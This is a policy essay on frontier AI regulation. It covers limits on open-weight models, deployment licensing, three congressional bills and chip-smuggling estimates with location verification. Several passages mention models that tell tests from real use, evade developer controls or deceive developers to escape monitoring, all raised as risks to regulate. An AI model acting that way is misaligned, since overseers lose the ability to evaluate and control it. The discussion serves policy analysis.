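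Opponents of a limit also doubt that one country could make it work. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capability. If Washington stopped American companies from publishing, foreign attackers and the programmers who now build on American models would download Chinese ones. Supporters of control can reply that several months is long enough to repair many software flaws. But this works only if defenders get early access to the closed model and use the time, and a lead of several months helps little in biology, where preparing a defence takes years.

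*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that open models have clear benefits, but that it is unclear how much more risk they pose than closed ones or how well safeguards designed for them will work. The industry letter's signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are difficult to trace or reverse. They disagree with supporters of control mainly about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate before someone publishes weights, which can't be undone.

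### Anthropic's position and its critics

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's refusal to sign in a statement a few days after the letter appeared. He says that Anthropic has never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His first concern is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He argues that it hardly matters whether that government publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army. His second concern is misuse and models with harmful aims. He thinks open weights may well make these risks worse, but he doesn't think barring American businesses from using open-weight models would help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

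He proposes three measures instead. The United States should tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment. It should also act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing before release. He accepts much of the letter's argument about access and competition, but not its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine campaign takes years.

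Mike Masnick, writing for Techdirt (2026), accused Anthropic of opposing a ban while asking for restrictions on everything that makes open models good. If testing catches dangerous models however they were made, he argued, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only protects Anthropic from cheaper rivals. He also thought complaints about distillation were inconsistent with how the leading companies had trained their own models, using whatever information they could get, including pirated books in Anthropic's case. Mandatory testing could become a formality that only the largest companies can afford.

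The distillation argument holds for Amodei's second concern but not for his first. An American test would not bind a foreign government that trained a model in secret, and hindering distillation might slow that government down. But that is an argument about national power. Mishcon de Reya likewise observes that Anthropic's emphasis on China may be sound American policy without being a safety argument. Anthropic would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, so the cost of regulation depends on where the government sets the capability threshold.

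Mandatory testing also acts as a conditional limit on publication, narrower than a ban and based on evidence about each model. If a closed model fails its test, the developer can add a filter or refuse certain customers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove or ignore such protections, so if the model is dangerous without them, the only effective remedy is to withhold the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes a similar limit, keeping its two lower tiers open and withholding weights only in the top tier. Amodei adds that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means that China would have to agree to it.

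### Trading cooperation for open releases

Leading AI companies want to share information about security threats, including theft and distillation of their models, but fear that antitrust law will treat their cooperation as collusion. A bill described by Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, would ease that fear. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* that such protection, called a safe harbour, go only to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule. Each version would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

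The think tank argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are occasional and voluntary, so nobody can plan around them. It adds that Chinese models' safeguards are easier to bypass. A release schedule would give developers an American alternative, and the evaluation would screen out models too dangerous to release.

The plan's effect depends largely on how soon companies release their models. If American companies published models a year old while Chinese open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, the releases would add little danger but would also attract few users. Earlier releases would compete better but leave less time to discover what the models can do. The plan also works only if companies value the safe harbour more than the sales they would lose. Some critics oppose the exemption itself. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*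 (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for it a ruse. A related proposal, *Position* (2025), would require frontier companies to release small "analog" models, giving outside researchers something to study while the most capable weights stayed private.

### Openness in components

Both proposals treat openness as something a developer can grant in part. *Unbundling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, centres on this idea and recommends deciding separately about each component of an AI system. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) also notes that developers can choose which assets to release, to whom and when. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of options, in which a developer can let people use a model only through its own application, let other programs send it requests, let customers fine-tune it on the developer's servers,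 or publish the weights. Complete openness would include the training data and code as well. Meta's Llama models, which people often call open source, came with restrictive licences and without the training code.

Some of the benefits in the industry letter don't require publishing the weights. Small companies can build products on a hosted model, and some can adapt it through a fine-tuning service. A government could require developers to give selected researchers and security teams deeper access, including supervised access to the weights. This would bring some of the scrutiny and defensive help described in the letter, though from fewer people, chosen by the developer or the government. But complete privacy and independence from the provider require a copy that the provider can't reach, which also makes misuse hard to stop. Gomes sees no way to separate the benefits from the risks in the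 weights, so he turns to controls in the chips.

Some developers would publish weights in stages. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, proposes starting with monitored access and widening it only as the evidence supports, up to full release of the weights, according to SmarterX. Each stage would show how people use the model. But customers of a monitored service know that the company is watching and usually can't remove its safeguards, so their behaviour is an imperfect guide to what people will do with a private copy. Testers can partly make up for this by removing the safeguards before release and measuring what the model can then do.

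## The case for licensing deployed models, and for regulating uses or companies instead

Chips and model weights do no harm by themselves. A model has to run before it can help someone break into a network or do damage that nobody asked for, so supporters of licensing want the government to step in at that point. A deployment licence is official permission to put a model to use, usually by offering it to the public. To get one, the developer has to show that the model is safe enough.

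Testers can find out what a model can do by asking it to perform tasks, while a compute threshold is only an indirect sign of its possible abilities. They can also examine the filters and account checks around a hosted model, which often determine whether customers can use a dangerous ability. As long as the weights stay private, the provider can fix, restrict or withdraw a model that proves dangerous.

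Governments already license some other dangerous products. An American drug company must convince the Food and Drug Administration, with clinical trial data, that a new drug is safe and effective. An aircraft maker needs the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify each design. Both agencies can also restrict a product after approving it. In 2019, after two crashes, the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for twenty months.

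OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, before Washington turned against AI regulation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers above a compute threshold to submit their systems to the Department of Energy for evaluation before deploying them. Violators would face steep daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

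### Amodei's argument

Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, took up the idea in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He explains that Anthropic had previously supported only transparency laws because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law written in 2023 might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real risks. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, removed that uncertainty for cybersecurity, and that biological risks may follow soon.

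He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model with unacceptable risks. Developers would also have to protect their weights and promptly report safety incidents.

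The comparison with drugs is awkward for him, because in the same essay he complains that a typical drug takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. He wants regulators to speed up before AI overwhelms them with new treatments. In seven years, a developer could train the example model 73 times in a row on the same 10,000 chips. A licensing authority for AI would have to decide in weeks, using tests much less mature than clinical trials.

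Amodei also has reason to doubt that a statute could fix the right tests in advance. Anthropic found that unimportant requirements in its voluntary safety policy could take up 95 percent of the compliance effort while the policy left out serious risks. A company can revise its policy when this happens, but Congress rarely revises a law so quickly. This favours a short statute that names the risks and lets an agency update the tests, although an agency can misuse that much discretion.

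Critics suspect a commercial motive. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* likens the proposal to letting drug developers write approval rules so costly that generic manufacturers cannot enter the market. The compute threshold would exempt most small companies, but it would have to rise as computing gets cheaper, or it would gradually cover them.

### From application to appeal

Suppose a law requires a licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer of the example model knows before training starts that it will need a licence, and can apply during training. The law could instead require a licence from each company that offers the model to users. That makes sense if each company adds its own safeguards, but hundreds of companies might then have to apply for licences to offer the same popular open-weight model.

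Evaluators would next test the model for the risks named in the law. They might have it attack a simulated computer network or measure whether its advice helps people with difficult laboratory work. They would need to test it with and without its safeguards, because the safeguards may no longer work if someone publishes or steals the weights. A model could pass and still be dangerous, because evaluators may miss an ability that a determined user would find later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

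Amodei would accept either a government agency or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress chose private evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This rule would stop developers from paying for a favourable result, but evaluators would still have a reason to please developers who might hire them again. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a government team might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. That would require a capable agency, probably the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),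 the Commerce Department's AI testing body, with enough staff to keep up with every frontier release.

Under a true licence, a developer may not release a model until the agency approves it, so delays at an understaffed agency would keep safe models off the market. Under a blocking power, the developer may release the model unless the agency objects, so the same delays would let dangerous models through. Amodei's proposal combines compulsory testing with a blocking power.

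The legal standard matters as much as the tests. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Requiring imminence sets a high bar, because if a model could guide someone through months of work on a pathogen, the harm would be foreseeable on the day of release but arguably not imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic had promised to revise the draft.

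After approval, the provider would watch for misuse and report incidents, and the authority could suspend the licence. The hard part is deciding when a changed model needs a new licence. Providers update hosted models often, and a small amount of further training can weaken safeguards or add abilities. Providers would put off security fixes if every update needed approval, but without any further approval a developer could license a weak version and then improve it. A law could require a new test after a set amount of extra training compute, or whenever the developer's own tests show a marked rise in a dangerous ability.

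Since nobody can recall published weights, the authority has reason to demand stronger evidence before publication than before a hosted release.

A developer that loses a licensing decision could appeal to the American courts, which can already set aside arbitrary agency decisions. Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which in practice means written reasons and review by someone outside the agency. But leading open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so a developer that wins its appeal after a year has probably lost most of the model's commercial value. A useful appeal would have to take days or weeks, and a judge with so little time would tend to defer to the agency's experts. Constitutional protection for speech might further limit the licensing system, especially where the system covers publication.

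### The rules already in force

China comes closest to licensing deployed models. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The procedure is formally a filing, but it works much like a licence because companies wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch. More than 700 models had completed it by the end of 2025, which shows that a state can examine AI models in large numbers.

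The Chinese procedure mainly examines models' outputs. Under TC260-003, a 2024 technical standard, providers must test a model on at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. The first category of unacceptable content is material that violates "core socialist values". A 90 percent pass rate may be adequate for censoring public content in general, but it would be far too low for questions about biological weapons, where a single good answer could be enough to help an attacker. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover internal deployment. They also regulate services rather than weights, so publishing weights does not by itself require a filing.

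The European Union lets developers release models without asking permission. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must evaluate it, including by having people try to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself, order the developer to withdraw it and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the law's paperwork, but only if their models pose no systemic risk. The duties apply once a model is put on the European market, so a model that a company uses purely for internal processes can fall outside them.

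American state laws require less. After California's governor vetoed the tougher SB 1047 in 2024, state legislators moved from liability towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53 requires safety plans and incident reports but gives no official the power to stop a release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so the duties apply to published weights as well as hosted models.

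New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban, which was the part of the bill most like a licence.

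Federal review is formally voluntary under an executive order of 2 June 2026, which invited developers to submit frontier models for examination before release. Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this is de facto licensing. Later that month, the government used export law to stop two Anthropic models, which gives developers good reason to think that declining review is risky. A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

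An informal licence has most of the drawbacks of a formal one and fewer of the protections. The developer cannot point to a published standard that its model has met, and the public cannot check why officials approved one model and held up another. Lawfare concludes that if the federal government intends to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set standards and a process. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Axios that a review that holds up a finished product will come under pressure to end quickly and "could easily turn out to be rushed" (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026).

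### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals to write federal oversight into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

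Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, is the only one that creates a full licence. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would verify its safety. Hashim and colleagues observe that this would in effect formalise the administration's current practice. The licence would not by itself stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, because approval comes at release. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026) praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which could fill that gap.

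The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would go further by placing government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In a September letter to the Senate (ARI, 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had joined consumer and safety organisations in asking for mandatory government standards and more examination of models before both kinds of deployment.

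The draft also covers development. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or the inputs to their development, and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Since computing power is an input, a bill that starts from deployment could end up limiting how many chips a developer uses.

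Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would cover a case that ordinary criminal law handles badly, where a model breaks into someone's computer without being told to. This liability could be a heavy burden on developers who publish weights if it extended to copies that strangers had modified.

The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would receive emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would take effect in July 2028, about when Amodei's essay suggests AI could amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents the bill as setting minimum standards that states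 may exceed, so state laws could cover some of the wait. Maloy is the bill's only Republican sponsor, though the other two bills currently have none.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that its provisions on frontier models went from a 269-page discussion draft to a bill within seven weeks. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and others. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that it required risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by developer size. Its sponsors wanted uniform national rules instead of varying state laws. Trahan's revised version gives up that uniformity where states have stronger laws, and Obernolte has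 not formally joined it.

Even the discussion draft went beyond the state laws in one useful way. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft did not require actual harm for an event to count as a critical safety incident. A developer could therefore have to report a serious failure that hurt nobody, and regulators might learn enough from it to prevent the next one. But the draft left out a category of incident that the state laws include, in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring.

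| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it mainly binds | The release of advanced models | The developer, and its models in use and in development | The developer |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent organisations |
| Condition for release | Government approval | Government safety standards | No binding federal standard, though the government can block a dangerous model |
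| Internal deployment | Outside the approval step | Tested beforehand | Within the bill's stated aim of overseeing development as well as deployment |
| Published weights | Approval before publication, if publishing counts as release | Tests before publication, if publishing counts as external deployment | The developer's duties apply whether it hosts or publishes |

An American licensing requirement could not stop Moonshot AI from publishing weights in Beijing, but it could bar companies in the United States from hosting an unapproved Chinese model.

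### Leaving models alone and regulating uses

Some opponents of licensing think it wrongly treats a general technology as a product. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's Brain research team, compared AI models to electric motors when he argued against California's SB 1047 in 2024. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will put it in a bomb. Ng would therefore regulate the applications. When the state's governor vetoed the bill, he similarly objected that it did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

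A use-based rule applies to what someone does with AI, whichever model is involved. Another part of the European Union's AI law takes this approach, setting requirements for systems used in hiring, lending and other sensitive decisions. Much of the necessary law already exists. Breaking into a hospital's network, for example, is a crime whether or not the attacker uses AI. Specialist agencies can also judge uses in their own fields. The FDA understands medical devices better than a new AI agency would, and it can require more evidence for a diagnostic tool than is needed for a program that drafts letters.

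Regulating uses avoids the need for a compute threshold and the arguments over what counts toward it. It also leaves researchers free to publish weights and puts the burden on people who choose a risky application. The case is strong for harms such as discrimination by a hiring system, because the employer is easy to identify, the harm is usually limited, and a court can order compensation.

Regulating uses works less well against catastrophic misuse. A criminal who plans to release a pathogen already faces the heaviest penalties, so a new offence would add little deterrence. The attacker may be abroad or impossible to identify, and no court can compensate thousands of dead. The developer is a known company that could have refused the request or fixed the model beforehand. Ng's comparison with a motor also fails here, because a model could tell its user how to build a bomb.

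Use-based rules also assume that a person chose the use, which is false if a model evades its developer's controls. Developer liability can partly fill this gap, and the Institute for Security and Technology regards it as the backstop that would create consequences for breaching other duties. But its effect depends on how courts define a developer's responsibility, and a company cannot fully pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

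Amodei raises a different objection, that regulators may burden beneficial uses too much. In fields such as medicine, he worries more that agencies will slow AI's progress than that they will miss dangers. A hospital that wants to use AI may also lack the staff to assess a model, while the developer has the experts and can do the work once for all its customers. Defenders of use-based rules can answer that the developer cannot foresee every setting. A model that passes all four of Amodei's tests might still give bad advice about a child's medicine. The two approaches therefore suit different harms, and a country could adopt both, though some work would be duplicated.

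### Supervising the company

In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the developer as a whole. Bank supervisors do something similar when they examine a bank's capital, managers and controls rather than approving each loan. An AI supervisor would examine how a company secures its weights and training methods, vets its staff, uses its unreleased models and decides what to release.

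A licensing test covers one model at one moment, but some of the worst risks arise before or between releases. The unreleased model in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, which trades on financial markets, might never be submitted for a licence, and a stolen training method would not be either. Toner also points out that an unreleased model can leak to an adversary or be misused by people inside the company, and suggests assessing each company's most capable models every quarter. Regular checks would also ease the pressure to approve a finished product quickly. But a developer with 10,000 chips could train the example model twice between quarterly assessments, so the company would have to report important changes as they happen.

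The July version of the FRONTIER Act used the kind of trigger Ball and Ramakrishnan favour. It tied coverage to a developer's investment in AI research and development, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Auditing a company's accounts is easier than counting the operations in a training run, and regulators can measure spending without deciding which phases of training to include. A developer could still divide the work among affiliates to stay below the threshold, so the law would need to add their budgets together.

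Supporters of licensing object that a company can follow sensible procedures and still release a model with a dangerous ability that nobody noticed. A supervisor that can only criticise those procedures may be unable to stop the release. Company-based regulation can include a power to stop releases, as the SAFE AI Act does, but it then also needs the tests and standards that a licence would require.

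Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice warns in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets and private records at risk. Supervising a whole company would expose more of both than testing one model. A database of every leading developer's methods would also be an obvious target for foreign spies. Keeping inspectors on site, so that the records stay on the company's own machines, would reduce that danger, but the inspectors could become too friendly with the people they inspect.

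Advocates of use-based rules object that a company's size is a poor guide to the harm its customers do. A small firm might use an old model to deny people loans unfairly, and supervision of frontier developers would not cover that firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach doesn't address that kind of harm, so ordinary consumer and anti-discrimination law would still have to.

The same problem affects catastrophic risk if dangerous models become cheap. Training the example model takes about 8.3 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the final run would cost less than $17 million, far below a threshold of, say, $1 billion a year in research spending. A company could therefore fall outside such a law and still produce a model that the European Union presumes to pose systemic risk. Supporters can reply that the biggest spenders usually reach a dangerous ability first, and that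 supervising them closely would warn the government before smaller companies catch up. But that warning is useful only if the government has another way to deal with the smaller companies once they catch up.

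## Whether chip controls can be enforced, and whether chips still track capability

A limit on chips fails if smugglers can easily get around it, or if developers learn to build dangerous models with few chips. Nearly all the evidence on smuggling comes from the American controls on China. In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

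### How many chips smugglers have moved

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. The 90 percent range runs from roughly 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS used press investigations to estimate the number of dealers and the number of chips per dealer, then multiplied the two. It also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

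Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the count to the end of 2025. It uses H100-equivalents, so a chip 2.5 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.5. The median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways and combined the results. The first calculation starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say have left legitimate supply chains, discounts allegations that may be false, and adds an allowance for undiscovered cases. The second follows CNAS in multiplying the number of dealers by sales per dealer inside China. The medians, about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively, are fairly close, although both calculations use some of the same press reports.

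Most of the uncertainty comes from the undiscovered cases. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters have found between 10 and 80 percent of the diverted chips, and nobody knows how to narrow that range.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025 without naming its source. The figure probably comes from Epoch AI, whose median for those two years is 466,000 actual chips. The other possible source is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's comparison lists that estimate as about 378,000 chips, so if the figure came from ChinaTalk, someone confused H100-equivalents with actual chips. The discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate. For example, ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single case.

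In that case, the largest indictment so far, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips through a front company. Prosecutors state outright only that servers worth $510 million reached China, in April and May 2025, although Epoch AI reads other passages of the indictment as suggesting that at least half of the chips did. The next largest case, which is not a prosecution, involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

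Allegations involving Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of the diverted computing power on Epoch AI's list, and no court has yet ruled on either case. The better-established cases are much smaller, such as a plea deal involving Hao Global that covers 1,776 H100s.

Trade statistics can provide evidence of smuggling even when no one is caught. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because two countries' records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

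Even at the low estimate of 290,000 H100s, the smuggled chips could together perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold, in ten days at 40 percent of their peak speed. No single developer has them all, since dealers sell to many buyers. But the controls have clearly not kept China from getting enough chips to train a large model. At most they limit how many such models its companies can train and how many users they can serve. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

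### Locating a chip by its signal delay

BIS uses trade data, intelligence, industry tips and visits to buyers to detect smuggling. It has trouble following a chip that passes from a server maker to a distributor and then a reseller, often without entering the United States. Smugglers can also deceive inspectors. Gregory Allen, an export-control analyst, told a House committee in 2025 that smugglers who learned of an inspection in advance had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines for the inspectors to find.

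Location verification means checking where a chip physically is after its sale. The leading method measures how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip proves its identity with a cryptographic key stored inside it. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. In general:

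maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables bend and network equipment adds delay. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer, because the signal can't travel faster than light. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy therefore considers the method hard to fake (*Location Verification for AI Chips*). It is less precise than satellite positioning, but satellite signals are easy to imitate and pass poorly through the walls of a data centre.

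Suppose a company in southern Malaysia buys a chip and the trusted server is in Singapore. Shenzhen, the Chinese city where dealers openly sold H100s, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Shenzhen without revealing which building the chip is in. A reply after 30 milliseconds could mean that the chip is in China or that the network is slow.

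Verifying a chip's location by its response time works less well near China's border. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from China, so a server there could confirm that a chip is outside China only if the chip's reply arrived within 1.5 milliseconds, and an ordinary network may be too slow for that.

None of this would cost much. Transformer cites estimates of less than $1 million for the software update and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 trusted servers, at about $25,000 each. A demonstration on H100s used rented cloud servers, which could be cheaper. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists several checks that could be working in about a year.

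Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key inside it. A smuggler could then send the chip to China and leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer location checks with the stolen key. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by the physical quirks of its hardware, which are harder to move to another machine. Their method recognised up to 100 percent of chips, but only in small-scale tests.

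### CSET's comparison of methods

In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five kinds of location check: visits by inspectors, chips sent in by post, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, guesses based on the networks a chip connects to, and signal delay. They said an effective method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only visits and signal delay met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

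The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of each method and how many diverted chips it would detect. Visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay did. Because this ranking held across so many scenarios, it is fairly robust to the researchers' assumptions, but a simulation can't show how real smugglers would respond. Feldgoise told Tavenner that location checks would make smuggling more expensive and deter some of it, but that nobody can know how much.

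He also said that signal delay has serious limitations and that preventing smuggling completely would be impossible. A suspicious reply only gives BIS a lead that its officers still have to investigate, so CSET recommends keeping physical inspections for that purpose.

A smuggler could also avoid location checks by keeping the chip offline. A missed check is useful to investigators only if the law requires owners to respond regularly, and even then an owner in China can ignore the request. Location checks are most useful when a shipment first goes missing and officials can still stop the same company from buying more. They do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that are probably already in China.

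### The Chip Security Act and the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks on exported chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose them, up from 180 days in the original. Rehman objects to the longer deadline, and also to the bill's description of audits as "periodic", because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Nuclear inspectors rely on short-notice visits for this reason.

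The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia apparently disagreed in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who has worked on the technical details, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said they could of course do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is second-hand, but it fits the successful demonstration on H100s, and the technical objection now looks weak.

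A more serious objection is that foreign customers may prefer other suppliers if they think Washington can watch or disable their chips. Chinese officials have already questioned the security of Nvidia's products. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that, under its own text, the bill cannot be read to require a kill switch or a device that stops a chip from working in certain places. But Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify the licence before connecting. Customers therefore have some grounds to fear that location checks will lead to remote control.

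Critics also doubt that a chip's location shows who is using it or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or training a model for a firm with ties to China. That is a fair point about rented chips, but it doesn't show that officials should ignore a chip that has left Singapore.

Congress is likely to settle the question in the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the addition of three chip bills on 3 December 2026. He was the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. By 4 December they had not released the final text. As Faisal describes the agreement:

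- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The act also targets Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely.
- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
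- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chip-making equipment and give allies 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

The choice between tracking and inventory monitoring could matter greatly, because inventory software is one of the methods that failed CSET's security test. Nvidia announced on 30 November that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. If the department accepted such software without an independent check, a careful smuggler could go undetected even with the law in force.

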